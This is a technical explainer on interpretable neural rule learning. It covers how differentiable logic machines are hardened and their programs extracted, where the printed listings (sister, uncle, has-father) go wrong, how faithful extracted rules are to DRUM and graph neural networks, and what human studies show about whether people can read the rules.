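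The temperature still mattered because it affects the borrowed gradient. Final accuracy was 57.5% at a temperature of 1 and 48.0% at 2. Training was fastest at 0.25, coming close to its best accuracy in less than half as many steps as at 1.

### Noise or commitment

Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the noise. They show that adding noise to the scores is roughly equivalent to penalising sharp curvature in the error. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where changing the weights, as hardening does, has little effect on the error. When they kept the noise but went back to soft blends, the gap was smaller than with ordinary training but larger than with the full method.

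Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, disputes this explanation. Kim tested all four combinations of noise and commitment on the handwritten digits of MNIST and measured the largest gap for each at a temperature of 2:

| Computation during training | No noise | Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of all gates | 24% | 40% |
| Single gate | 0% | 1% |

Noise alone widened the gap, while computing with a single gate nearly or completely removed it. Kim's explanation is that a unit that outputs a blend of gates can hedge, lowering the error with an intermediate value that no single gate produces. Hardening removes that value. A unit that has to use one gate at a time cannot hedge in this way.

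By this classification, the DLM uses the worst combination, since it computes with blends and adds Gumbel noise. Its success is still consistent with Kim's result, because the DLM ends with almost no noise and a temperature of about 0.5, and Kim found that blends have only a small gap when the temperature is low. The DLM's results with constant noise support this explanation, since 68% of runs succeeded, compared with 95% when the noise decreased. Noise seems to help a DLM explore, provided that it fades before hardening.

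Kim found that when computing with single gates was combined with Gumbel noise, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 50% at low temperatures. Kim's remedy, CAGE, adapts only the temperature of the borrowed gradient, lowering it as the network becomes more confident. Without noise in the choice of gate, CAGE reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST and over 58% on CIFAR-10, with no gap from the choice of gates at any temperature tested.

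When the gap is zero, hardening changes nothing, but the network may still be inaccurate. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) describes such a case in a system that assembles Boolean functions from basic parts. Soft choices with a falling temperature reached 100% accuracy within 100 steps, while single choices with Gumbel noise settled early on a poor combination and stayed at 88.5%. This small experiment may be a better guide than image classification for learning exact rules, which is the DLM's purpose.

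### Fewer numbers per gate

Another group of remedies changes what the network learns for each gate. The 16 weights of a gate overlap, which is why the option with the largest weight in the example with a, b and "a or b" was not the closest. Rüttgers and colleagues replace them with four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each line of the gate's truth table. Hardening rounds each number separately, which always gives the gate closest to the soft one. In the example, the four numbers would be 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, and rounding them gives "a or b".

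They tested the change on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. In convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, hardened accuracy was more than 1.3 times that of the 16-weight version when the networks were five times as deep as the original design. The accuracy of the soft versions differed by only a few percent, so most of the improvement came from a smaller discretization gap.

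*Fitting Multilinear Polynomials for Logic Gate Networks* (Kim, 2026) also uses four numbers, but as the coefficients of c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab. AND is ab, OR is a + b − ab, and "exactly one" is a + b − 2ab. Each of the 16 gates is a point in coefficient space, and hardening moves the learned point to the nearest gate.

Kim compared two ways to train the coefficients. The first moves to the nearest gate at every training step, so it has no gap. The second uses a weighted average of nearby gates and had a gap of at most 0.2% on the main datasets and 1% on a small logical task. The second was more accurate after hardening, scoring 59.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 56.0% for the first. It lost only 0.5 percentage points on that task when the depth increased to 12 layers, while the original 16-weight method lost 37.3.

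Much of that loss comes from vanishing gradients. For every gate, the list of 16 also contains its negation. If both have the same weight w, they contribute w·g + w·(1 − g) = w, which does not depend on the inputs. With 16 equal weights, the whole output is constant and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. A DLM slot largely avoids this problem because it offers only the plain predicates or only the negated ones.

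The four-number method does not work for the DLM, however, because it requires a gate with two fixed inputs, and so a truth table of four lines. A DLM unit has to select its inputs from dozens of predicates, whose joint truth table would be far too long.

### When confident choices are still wrong

Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that hardening a network is not always safe, even when every choice has nearly all its weight on one option. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the network adds up 1,000 units, each with a weight of 0.01 on "always true" and 0.99 on "always false". The soft total is exactly 10, but hardening turns every unit into "always false", so the total drops to 0. With more units, each choice can be even closer to certain while the error stays the same.

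A DLM does not sum its units, and its quantifiers take a maximum or minimum, so small leftover values have fewer ways to accumulate, but they can still grow through repeated ORs. If each of seven layers ORed a predicate with itself, a value of 0.01 would rise to 0.72, which rounds to "true". The published DLMs for the family and graph tasks have five to nine layers.

Gerlach also measured how well different signals predict the damage from hardening a single gate. In one design, the spread of a gate's weights predicted the damage poorly, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.37 depending on the layer. Multiplying the change in the gate's output by the gradient of the error with respect to that output gave correlations between 0.74 and 0.99, and ordinary training already computes these gradients.

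Gerlach used this signal to fix gates one by one during training. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network of this design scored 66.3%, compared with 64.6% when the gates were hardened only at the end. Fixing all the gates at once, two thirds of the way through training, scored 66.4%, so fixing them one by one added nothing here. CAGE scored 63.3%, below ordinary soft training with hardening at the end, even though its gap from the choice of gates was zero.

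A user can directly measure the damage that hardening does to a DLM. A network for the family tasks has only a few hundred slots, so the user can harden them one at a time and record how the error changes. This test shows where the network still depends on a blend of predicates, although it can miss damage that appears only when several slots change together.

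## Extracting the program and reading what it says

If hardening leaves a DLM's answers unchanged, a written program can replace the network. Zimmer and colleagues extract the program in four steps:

1. Switch off the noise and harden every slot and operator.
2. Start at the output and write down the two predicates it uses. Do the same for each of those predicates, and continue back to the input facts.
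3. Drop every predicate that this trace never reaches.
4. Simplify what remains, for example by replacing "P and P" with P.

A short script can do the first three steps. For the fourth, Zimmer and colleagues say that post-processing can easily remove the redundant parts, but they don't give a procedure.

Step 3 removes most of the network. A five-layer DLM for a family task has more than a hundred units, but each unit uses only two predicates, so the trace can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 of them. For the nine-layer networks that learned to identify maternal great-uncles and paths of up to six steps, the limit is about 150 rules. Zimmer and colleagues print programs for four of the ten family and graph tasks, all from five-layer networks, with 7 to 14 rules each.

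Earlier readable systems also let a user inspect the rules with the largest weights. Zimmer and colleagues point out that these rules may not generalize, because the weight is usually spread over several rules. The DLM's accuracy figures for the family and graph tasks, by contrast, come from hardened networks, so they measure how well the extracted programs perform.

### Grandparents: from seven rules to three

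The family tasks use four input relations. Father(a, b) means that b is a's father, and Mother, Son and Daughter work the same way. The table gives the program that Zimmer and colleagues extracted for "b is a's grandparent", with slightly shortened names. The layers can be inferred from which rules use which others.

| Layer | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child1(a, b) ← Son(a, b) ∨ Daughter(a, b) | b is a's child |
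| 1 | Child2(a, b) ← Son(a, b) ∨ Daughter(a, b) | b is a's child |
| 2 | GCP(a, b, c) ← Child2(a, c) ∧ Child2(c, b) | b is a's grandchild, through c |
| 2 | GPC1(a, b, c) ← Child1(c, a) ∧ Child1(b, c) | b is a's grandparent, through c |
| 3 | GPC2(a, b, c) ← GPC1(a, b, c) ∨ GCP(b, a, c) | b is a's grandparent, through c |
| 4 | GP(a, b) ← ∃c GPC2(a, b, c) ∧ ∃c GPC2(a, b, c) | b is a's grandparent |
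| 5 | Grandparent(a, b) ← GP(a, b) ∧ GP(a, b) | b is a's grandparent |

The printed version omits the number from the second "Child1" in the rule for GPC1. The omission is harmless because Child1 and Child2 have the same definition.

That shared definition also allows the first simplification, which merges the two into a single predicate, Child. Next, GCP(b, a, c) expands to Child(b, c) ∧ Child(c, a). These are the two conditions of GPC1(a, b, c) in the opposite order, so GPC2 is an OR of two equal predicates and reduces to GPC1. The last two rules each join a predicate to itself, so they reduce to a single ∃c. Three rules remain, the same three that Zimmer and colleagues give:

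- Child(a, b) ← Son(a, b) ∨ Daughter(a, b)
- GPC1(a, b, c) ← Child(c, a) ∧ Child(b, c)
- Grandparent(a, b) ← ∃c GPC1(a, b, c)

Each step uses only the laws of logic, so the short program gives the same answers as the long one for every possible family. A reader can also easily see that the rules are correct, because b is a's grandparent exactly when some child of b has a as a child. Reading the rules establishes this more firmly than testing them on any number of families could.

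The three rules fit in three layers, so a five-layer network has to carry its result through two more layers. The four printed programs do this by pairing a predicate with itself, though they could have used the constants True and False instead.

### "Has a father" becomes "has a mother"

Zimmer and colleagues print the nine-rule program for "has a father", the earlier example of interchangeable predicates, without simplifying or discussing it, so the simplification below was done by hand from their listing. F means "a has a father", or ∃b Father(a, b), and M means "a has a mother", or ∃b Mother(a, b).

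| Printed rule | Simplified | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pred1(a) ← F ∧ M | F ∧ M | |
| Pred2(a) ← F ∨ M | F ∨ M | |
| Pred3(a) ← M ∨ M | M | repetition |
| Pred4(a) ← Pred1(a) ∨ Pred2(a) | F ∨ M | anyone with both parents has at least one |
| Pred5(a) ← Pred3(a) ∨ Pred3(a) | M | repetition |
| Pred6(a) ← Pred4(a) ∧ Pred5(a) | M | anyone with a mother has at least one parent |
| Pred7(a) ← Pred6(a) ∨ Pred6(a) | M | repetition |
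| Pred8(a) ← Pred6(a) ∨ Pred6(a) | M | repetition |
| HasFather(a) ← Pred7(a) ∧ Pred8(a) | M | repetition |

The whole program reduces to HasFather(a) ← ∃b Mother(a, b), which checks for a recorded mother instead of a recorded father. It therefore gives the wrong answer for anyone with only one recorded parent.

All ten training runs on this task nevertheless scored 100%, probably because of how the families were generated. Zimmer and colleagues used the same data generator as the NLM experiments. Dong and colleagues describe it as simulating a family growing over time, in which each new person receives a random sex and either random parents or none. The generator also marries single men and women to each other. These marriages and the program's perfect score both suggest that the generator assigns parents as a couple, although Dong and colleagues do not state this outright.

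In such families, the rules "has a father", "has a mother", "has both" and "has either" all fit the data perfectly. More or larger families from the same generator would not help to choose between them. The usual test of generalization, from 20 people to 100, therefore could not detect the substitution, but a reader can find it in a few minutes. An NLM trained on these families might also have learned "has a mother", and its score would be the same.

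### Sisters and uncles: missing arguments

The programs for "has a sister" and "uncle" are harder to read, because the listings leave out information. The sister program begins with three rules:

- Pred1(a, b) ← Daughter(b, a) ∧ Mother(a, b)
- Pred2(a, b) ← Daughter(b, a) ∧ Father(a, b)
- Pred3(a, b) ← Daughter(b, a) ∨ Mother(a, b)

The next two rules use these predicates with three arguments instead of two:

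- Pred4(a, b) ← Pred2(b, a, c) for some c, and Pred1(b, a, c) for some c
- Pred5(a, b) ← Pred3(b, a, c) for some c, and Pred1(b, a, c) for some c

The remaining rules make HasSister(a) true when some person satisfies Pred4 with a and some person satisfies Pred5 with a.

Zimmer and colleagues removed expansions and reductions from the grandparent program "for better legibility", and they seem to have done the same for the sister program. The grandparent listing still shows which person each condition is about, but the sister listing does not. Pred1 must involve three people, and its two conditions could apply to any two of them.

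If we ignore the third argument, Pred4(a, b) requires a to be both the father and the mother of b. Nobody could satisfy that, so by this rule nobody would have a sister. The DLM scored 100% on this task in all ten runs, so the error must be in the listing, not in the trained network.

One way to restore the missing arguments makes good sense:

Pred1(a, b, c) ← Daughter(c, a) ∧ Mother(b, c)

This means that a is a daughter of b's mother, c. If Pred2 and Pred3 follow the same pattern, Pred4(a, b) means that b is a daughter of both a's father and a's mother. Pred5 adds nothing, because anyone who satisfies Pred4 also satisfies Pred5. The program then reduces to "a has a sister who shares both parents", which is correct for families without half-siblings.

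This reconstruction is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the listing. Each condition could apply to any of six ordered pairs of the three people, which gives 36 versions of each rule and 36³ = 46,656 versions of the three rules together. Many of these are equivalent or make no sense, but the listing should show which version is meant.

The uncle program has 14 rules and the same problem. These are the ones that matter most:

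- Pred2(a, b) ← Daughter(b, a) ∨ Son(b, a)
- Pred5(a, b, c) ← ¬Mother(a, b) ∧ Mother(a, b)
- Pred8(a, b) ← Pred5(a, b, c) for some c (a condition that the listing repeats)
- Pred9(a, b) ← Pred4(b, a, c) for some c, and Pred6(b, a, c) for no c
- Pred10(a, b, c) ← ¬Pred2(b, a) ∨ Pred3(a, b)
- Pred11(a, b) ← Pred8(a, b) ∧ Pred7(b, a)
- Pred12(a, b, c) ← ¬Pred9(a, b) ∨ Pred10(b, c, a)
- Pred13(a, b) ← Pred12(a, b, c) for every c, and ¬Pred11(a, b)

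Under the final rule, b is the uncle of a when Pred13(a, b) is true. Pred9 uses Pred4, whose printed definition is Father(a, b) ∧ Father(a, b).

Suppose a reader again ignores the extra arguments and applies the rules to two unrelated people, a and b. Pred5 is a contradiction, so Pred8 and Pred11 are false. Pred9(a, b) is also false, because it requires a to be b's father. This makes Pred12 true for every c, so Pred13 is true and the program classifies b as a's uncle. Checking the remaining cases gives the same answer for every pair of people.

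Missing arguments may not be the only fault in this listing. If two people have no recorded relatives, any statement that either of them is or has a mother, son or daughter is false. Pred5 and Pred2 are then false whichever people their conditions refer to. That makes Pred11 false and Pred10 and Pred12 true, so the program still outputs "uncle". The listing may also contain a wrong sign, or the test families may have included no such pair. Neither would change the measured accuracy of the trained network, which reached 100% on uncles in all ten runs.

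Missing arguments also make the listing risky to simplify. As printed, Pred4 repeats "b is a's father" and looks redundant. With three people, it could be Father(a, c) ∧ Father(b, c). This would mean that a and b have the same father, a natural condition in a rule about uncles. Pred5 looks like a contradiction, but it could mean that c is the mother of b and not of a. A program that simplified the listing by the laws of logic would delete both conditions.

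Copying a rule can introduce further errors. One plain-text copy of Zimmer and colleagues' paper omits the negation signs, so Pred3 changes from "a is not b's son, or a is b's mother" to "a is b's son, or a is b's mother".

### Comparison with handwritten rules

Zimmer and colleagues also give a handwritten definition for each task. The table counts rules and the conditions on their right-hand sides.

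| Task | Printed program | Simplified program | Handwritten definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 7 rules, 14 conditions | 3 rules, 5 conditions | 1 rule, 4 conditions |
| Has a father | 9 rules, 18 conditions | 1 rule, 1 condition (wrong parent) | 1 rule, 1 condition |
| Has a sister | 8 rules, 16 conditions | uncertain | 2 rules, 3 conditions |
| Uncle | 14 rules, 28 conditions | uncertain | 2 rules, 8 conditions |

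The raw programs have 3.5 to 18 times as many conditions as the handwritten ones. In the two cases where a reader can reliably simplify the program, most of the difference disappears, so length before simplification is a poor measure of how complicated the learned rule is.

The learned grandparent rule even has an advantage over the handwritten one, which is

Grandparent(a, b) ← ∃c ((Son(b, c) ∧ Father(a, c)) ∨ (Daughter(b, c) ∧ Mother(a, c))).

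The handwritten rule needs records that list each person's parents and children. The learned rule uses only Son and Daughter, so it would still work on records that list only each person's children. Both rules would fail on records that list only parents.

The handwritten definitions also have problems. The one for sisters makes b a sister of a if b is a daughter of a's mother. In an ordinary logic program, two variables can stand for the same person, so every woman with a recorded mother would be her own sister. Dong and colleagues avoid this by requiring the objects in a relation to differ, but anyone copying the rule into Prolog has to add the condition b ≠ a. The reconstructed DLM rule for sisters needs this condition too.

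Another definition is wrong under either convention. It is for graph nodes with exactly two outgoing edges:

2-OutDegree(x) ← ∃y ∀z, k (HasEdge(x, y) ∧ ¬HasEdge(x, z) ∧ ¬HasEdge(x, k))

This requires an edge to y and no edge to any z or k. If all the nodes must differ, the rule describes a node with exactly one outgoing edge, at least in graphs of four or more nodes. If they may coincide, no node satisfies the rule, because z could be y. Dong and colleagues' rule with four different nodes is correct. The DLM's perfect score on this task suggests that only the printed definition is wrong, not the training data. As with HasFather, a careful reader can find the mistake without running anything.

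### Making an extracted program usable

An extraction script should print every rule with all of its variables, including those that expansion added, and state whether different variables must stand for different objects. The listing will be longer, but a computer can run it, so the user can check whether it gives the same answers as the hardened network. That check would have exposed the faults in the sister and uncle listings.

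Simplification should come after this check, and a program can do most of it. The grandparent and father examples need only a few laws: "P and P", "P or P", "P or (P and Q)" and "P and (P or Q)" all equal P, and two predicates with the same definition can become one. A truth table can fully check a short program without quantifiers over several people. The father program depends only on F and M, so its table needs only four lines.

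Some simplifications also depend on facts about the subject matter. In the uncle program, Pred6 is printed as ¬Son(b, a) ∧ Daughter(b, a). A reader who knows that nobody is both a son and a daughter can shorten this to Daughter(b, a), provided that both conditions concern the same two people. Recording such assumptions separately is useful because, unlike the laws of logic, they may fail on new or badly entered data.

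The next task is to find out what each invented predicate means, and small examples help. Suppose Ann has a son, Ben, and Ben has a daughter, Cleo. Child(Ann, Ben) is true and Child(Ben, Ann) is false, so the second argument is the child. Someone who read Child(a, b) as "a is a child of b" would wrongly conclude that the grandparent program finds grandchildren. For the same family, GPC1(Cleo, Ann, Ben) is true and GPC1(Ann, Cleo, Ben) is false, which confirms that it finds the grandparent.

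Finally, the user should look for predicates that coincide in the training data by calculating each candidate's value for every person and grouping the candidates that always agree. In the family tasks, a first-layer unit for single people has only eight candidates besides the constants and negations, one for each combination of the four relations and two quantifiers. If every child has two recorded parents, "has a father" and "has a mother" form one group. The four predicates of the form "everyone else is a's father" form another, because they are false for everybody in a family of 20.

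When a program uses a predicate from such a group, the user cannot tell from the data whether it is the right one. They have to decide from knowledge of the task or add examples that separate the candidates, such as a child whose father is recorded but whose mother is not. To fix the HasFather program, the user can replace Mother with Father in the simplified rule without retraining the network.

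## Testing whether extracted rules match the model and are understood

An extracted program may give different answers from the system that makes the predictions, or it may give the same answers but be written in a form that nobody can follow. Computers can check for the first problem, but finding the second takes experiments with people.

### Sound, complete and faithful

A rule is sound for a model if the model derives everything that the rule derives. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything that the model derives. A program that is both sound and complete is faithful. Let P(D) be the conclusions that a program P draws from a set of facts D, and M(D) the conclusions of the model:

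- P is sound if P(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D.
- P is complete if M(D) ⊆ P(D) for every D.

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions and illustrates them with a model that suggests diagnoses. An incomplete program leaves some of the model's diagnoses unexplained, while an unsound one contains rules that produce diagnoses the model would not make.

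The words "for every D" make this a strict standard. Testing sample inputs can reveal that a rule is unsound, but cannot prove that it is sound. Sample tests should also report soundness and completeness separately. Few pairs of people in a family are uncle and nephew or niece, so an empty program that never concludes anything would agree with a perfect model on nearly all pairs. It would be sound but derive none of the model's conclusions.

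As the HasFather program shows, a faithful program can still be wrong.

### Using the program or only printing it

The simplest way to guarantee a faithful program is to make predictions with the hardened program itself, because there is then no separate model whose predictions could differ from the program's.

Copying errors remain possible, as the sister and uncle listings show. A user can look for them by running the listing and the hardened network on every possible small scene. Three people and four family relations allow 24 facts, which give 2^24, or about 16.8 million, sets of facts, and a computer can check them all. Agreement would not prove that the two versions match on larger families, but the fault in the uncle listing appears even when there are no facts at all.

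The other common practice is to let the soft model go on making the predictions and to print its most heavily weighted rules as an explanation. Suppose a model adds up the weights of all the rules that apply to a patient and diagnoses flu if the total exceeds 0.5:

- Flu(x) ← PositiveTest(x), weight 0.6
- Flu(x) ← Fever(x), weight 0.2
- Flu(x) ← Cough(x), weight 0.2
- Flu(x) ← Contact(x), weight 0.2

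| Facts about the patient | Total | Soft model | Only the heaviest rule | All four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive test | 0.6 | flu | flu | flu |
| fever, cough and contact | 0.6 | flu | no flu | flu |
| fever | 0.2 | no flu | no flu | flu |

The heaviest rule alone is sound but incomplete, since it misses the second patient. Adding the three light rules makes the program complete, but it then also diagnoses the third patient, which makes it unsound. The light rules have equal weights, so no cutoff can keep some of them and drop the others. A faithful program exists, but it contains a rule that was not on the list: Flu(x) ← Fever(x) ∧ Cough(x) ∧ Contact(x).

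### How much the printed rules leave out

Wang and colleagues studied this problem in DRUM, a system that learns rules from knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts about entities and the relations between them. DRUM learns chains such as "x had contact with z, and z has disease y". Wang and colleagues prove that its score for a conclusion about x and y is

score(x, y) = Σ (weight of rule r) × (number of ways to satisfy r for x and y),

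where the sum runs over all possible chains up to a fixed length. DRUM draws the conclusion if the score exceeds a threshold.

Low-weight rules can add up in this formula, and so can repeated uses of a single rule. If the contact rule has weight 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the model diagnoses flu in anyone who has had contact with at least two flu patients. Datalog, a simple rule language without "not", cannot express this condition, because two variables in a rule may stand for the same person. Some DRUM models therefore have no faithful Datalog program at all. Adding inequalities to the language solves the problem:

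Diagnose(x, y) ← Contact(x, z₁) ∧ Diagnose(z₁, y) ∧ Contact(x, z₂) ∧ Diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂

A user who prints only the rules whose own weight exceeds the threshold gets a sound program. Wang and colleagues measured how complete such programs are on 12 standard datasets, with four thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. The printed rules derived at most 6.25% of the model's conclusions, and in some cases none, so the rest had no printed explanation. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) had already found that the right settings guaranteed soundness but not completeness for Neural-LP, the system that inspired DRUM.

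If rules can contain inequalities, Wang and colleagues can extract a faithful program from any DRUM model, but their algorithm must consider every combination of chains and counts. Four relations, each usable in both directions, give 8 chains of length one and 64 of length two. Even if two matches of any length-two chain were always enough to reach the threshold, each target relation would have 2⁸ × 3⁶⁴ combinations, or about 9 × 10³².

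One of two practical alternatives is to build a rule for each prediction the model makes on a particular set of facts. The resulting program is sound on any set of facts but guaranteed complete only on the set used to build it, so a user has to repeat the extraction when the data change.

The other alternative changes the model by replacing its sums with maxima. Each conclusion then depends only on its strongest chain, and the chains that exceed the threshold form a faithful program. In the flu example, the second patient's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, so the model would no longer make the diagnosis that the printed rule could not explain. Both methods took less than three minutes on each of the 13 datasets in the main experiment.

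The restricted model's F1 score was within two percentage points of DRUM's on seven of these datasets. It was 6 to 14 points lower on the four that describe relations between word meanings, and on one small dataset it was 31.9%, compared with 85.4% for DRUM. On the remaining dataset, which covers family relations, it was 3.7 points higher.

One of the top-scoring rules from the family dataset was

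Uncle(x, y) ← Brother(x, z) ∧ Uncle(z, y).

A brother of y's uncle may be y's father rather than another uncle. Because the program is faithful, the model must also misclassify a father as his own children's uncle whenever the data record his brother as their uncle. The model's precision on this dataset was 93.3%, but that figure does not show which predictions are wrong.

### Networks that behave like rules

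A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each entity and updates it in each layer, using the entity's own numbers and those of its neighbours. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues) restricts such networks so that an equivalent Datalog program always exists. The weights cannot be negative, each layer takes the maximum over an entity's neighbours, and the functions applied to the totals never decrease as their input grows. These restrictions make the network monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can never remove a conclusion.

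A user can then check a rule with one small test. To find out whether Sibling(x, y) ← Sibling(y, x) is sound, the user gives the network only the fact Sibling(b, a) and checks whether the output contains Sibling(a, b). If it does, the rule is sound for every set of facts, because any larger set that satisfies the rule's condition contains a copy of this small one, and adding facts cannot remove the conclusion.

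Tena Cucala and colleagues also prove that only finitely many forms of rule matter for a given network. Testing all of them would produce a faithful program, but there are usually too many to test. Their experiments on 12 datasets covered rules with at most two conditions. These short rules had almost the same precision as the networks, and their recall (the share of true facts that they found) was only 1.6% lower on average. This is far better than the printed DRUM rules, which explained 6.25% or less.

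However, the programs had between 22 and about 90,000 rules, even after redundant ones were removed. In the largest program, a person could look up the rule behind a particular prediction, but could not read all the rules to find out what the network had learned.

The restrictions also prevent the networks from expressing "not" and from predicting a relation between two entities unless some input fact mentions both. This rules out the usual definition of a grandparent, because there may be no input fact that mentions both a child and their grandparent.

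An NLM could avoid this second limit, since its layers process all pairs and triples of objects. If its weights were non-negative and its only reduction were the maximum, it would also be monotonic, and the same small test should work for rules whose variables stand for different objects. Nobody appears to have tried this. Such an NLM could learn Grandparent but not Moveable, which depends on the absence of a block on top.

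### High accuracy without sound rules

Removing these restrictions can leave a network with no sound rules, even if its predictions are almost always right. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues examined R-GCN, a popular graph network that adds up the values of an entity's neighbours and allows negative weights, in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024). They applied known rules, such as S(x, y) ← R(x, y), to existing knowledge graphs and added the conclusions to the data. An ideal learner would recover these rules.

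On one dataset with particularly many such conclusions, the networks averaged 99.66% accuracy over ten random starts. Morris and colleagues nevertheless proved that no Datalog rule was sound for any of these networks, or for any they trained on the other datasets.

The proof relies on combining sums with negative weights. Suppose the fact R(a, b) raises the score for S(a, b) to 5, each irrelevant neighbouring fact lowers it by 0.01, and the network concludes S(a, b) if the score is at least 0. Ten irrelevant facts reduce the score to 4.9, so the network still concludes S(a, b), but a thousand reduce it to −5, and the network no longer follows the rule. Morris and colleagues showed how to construct such a counterexample for every predicate the networks could output.

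These counterexamples may need far more neighbours than any entity has in real data, so the networks might still follow the rules in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues suggest looking for a more relaxed definition of soundness. But sums can also cause errors at realistic sizes, as they did in the NLM that recognized grandparents perfectly in families of 20 but failed in families of 80.

Setting all negative weights to zero during training made the networks monotonic. On the dataset with 99.66% accuracy, the restricted networks scored 99.67%, and 98% of the added rules were sound for them. The restriction was much more costly when some of the added rules contained "not". Morris and colleagues tried intermediate settings on this kind of data, removing small weights until a chosen share of the outputs was monotonic:

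| Share of monotonic outputs required | Accuracy | Added rules without "not" that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.0% | 0% |
| more than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| more than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| more than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| all | 66.9% | 52% |

Part of this drawback comes from using a rule language without "not". A DLM can select negated predicates and show them in its program, so it can represent rules that need negation and remain readable. If users deploy the hardened program, they also don't need the small test for monotonic networks.

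### Later work on faithful rules

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the approach to networks that can link entities with no input fact in common. Making these networks monotonic usually lowered accuracy by around five percentage points on data with added rules, but raised it on several standard datasets.

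A large number of sound rules is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that answers "true" to everything makes every rule sound. In their results, an average of 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound for one type of model on a dataset of facts collected from the web. The model found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of its positive answers were correct.

In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied networks that average over an entity's neighbours. Such a network can compute whether at least half of the neighbours have property U. No formula built from "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all" can express this condition for graphs of every size. Some of these networks therefore have no faithful program in ordinary logic, however long.

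Morris and Horrocks can still give a sound rule for any single prediction if the weights are non-negative. The rule describes the surroundings of the entity the prediction is about, including how many neighbours it has. On an artificial dataset about universities, these rules averaged 25 conditions. Looking for a simpler sound rule first reduced the average to 11, which is still a lot to take in for one prediction.

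Some of the shortest rules were the most informative. One classified everything as a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to the data, where no relation points to a publication, so the network has almost no way to recognize one. Another rule classified everyone who advises a student as an assistant professor. The networks averaged 91.5% accuracy on this dataset, and the sound rules showed users what kind of mistakes to expect.

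For the NLM's own tasks, the closest results are still Hara and Watanabe's equivalence proofs.

### Can people use the rules?

None of these studies of faithful extraction tested whether readers could understand the rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may be hard to interpret because they contain many conditions.

The best evidence that learned rules can help people still comes from Muggleton and colleagues' disguised grandparent problem. However, the noughts-and-crosses experiment by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues suggests that longer or more demanding rules can do harm.

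Both experiments used programs from ILP systems. Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues provide evidence about rules from a neural network in *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*. Their system, RuleNN, classifies sentences, for example deciding whether a sentence in a legal contract concerns communication between the parties. One of its rules matches an action whose verb is "inform" or "transmit" and whose object is "notice".

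RuleNN closely resembles the DLM. Each condition in a rule is a softmax-weighted average of the available predicates, and the network multiplies the conditions together, as a DLM's AND unit does. Sen and colleagues trained it with 50 such units, each with up to four conditions.

The extraction keeps every combination of predicates that has a nonzero weight and is true of at least one training example, rather than only the heaviest predicate in each slot. This produced 188 rules for the communication label. The list omits the weights, so joining all the rules with "or" can give a positive answer where the network's score is low, as in the flu example.

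Sen and colleagues asked four data scientists who knew logic and language processing to select from these 188 rules the ones whose meaning they could verify. Using an interface that let them edit the rules and test them on the training data, each participant chose about six to eight rules in half an hour. The researchers then combined the selections of every possible group of three participants, which gave four sets of rules. Three of these sets beat a conventional neural text classifier by about 25% on the F1 score.

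In one edit, the participants used their knowledge to remove a rule's requirement that the verb be in the future tense. The future tense is common in contracts but not essential to the meaning of "communication". Removing the requirement raised the rule's recall by 5%, while its precision stayed at about 75%.

The study shows that a few experts could work productively with rules from a neural network, but it is weak evidence that they understood the rules. It did not test whether they could apply the rules to new sentences, and it had no comparison group that wrote rules from scratch. Any two of the four combined sets share two participants, so their results are not independent. The conventional classifier also had no help from experts. RuleNN had already outperformed it on this label before anyone edited the rules, scoring 0.79 against 0.65 on a measure that combines precision and recall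 across all thresholds.

Once a participant has removed a condition from a rule, the rule no longer describes what the network learned. This is an advantage if the edited rules replace the network, but it makes them unsuitable for explaining the network's predictions.

No published study appears to have tested people on a program extracted from a DLM. Zimmer and colleagues support their claim of readability with printed examples. The simplified grandparent program has three rules, about the length that helped readers in the earlier experiments. There is little reason to expect the incomplete uncle listing to help readers.

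The grandparent task would allow a direct test, because Muggleton and colleagues have already used that relation with human participants. Researchers could ask four groups the same questions. One group would see no program, one the DLM's raw seven-rule program, one the simplified version, and one the simplified version with meaningful names. Comparing the groups would show how much simplification and naming each contribute to understanding. Participants could also read the nine-rule HasFather program and say what it computes, to test whether readers other than its designers can find a mistake in a program with a perfect test score.

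## Learning readable policies from sparse rewards

In the family and graph tasks, every training example includes the correct answer, but in reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. A policy determines how the agent acts in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Rewards are sparse if the agent earns one only by completing the whole task, such as rebuilding an arrangement of blocks. DLMs learned readable policies for four simpler tasks in this way. On two harder tasks, Zimmer and colleagues obtained a good readable policy only by training the DLM to imitate a policy that already worked.

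### From a predicate to an action

In the blocks world, the DLM outputs the predicate Move(x, y), which has one value for each pair of objects. A softmax with a temperature of 0.01 turns these values into probabilities, and the agent samples its next move from them. In a hardened program every value is 0 or 1, so a move with value 1 is e^100 times as likely as one with value 0. In practice, the agent picks at random among the moves with value 1. If no move has value 1, it picks at random among all moves.

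Zimmer and colleagues keep the choice of a single move out of the program because several moves are often equally good. If block b is on a and block d is on c, an agent that has to put every block on the floor can move either b or d first. A program that always marked exactly one move would need extra rules to rank the two.

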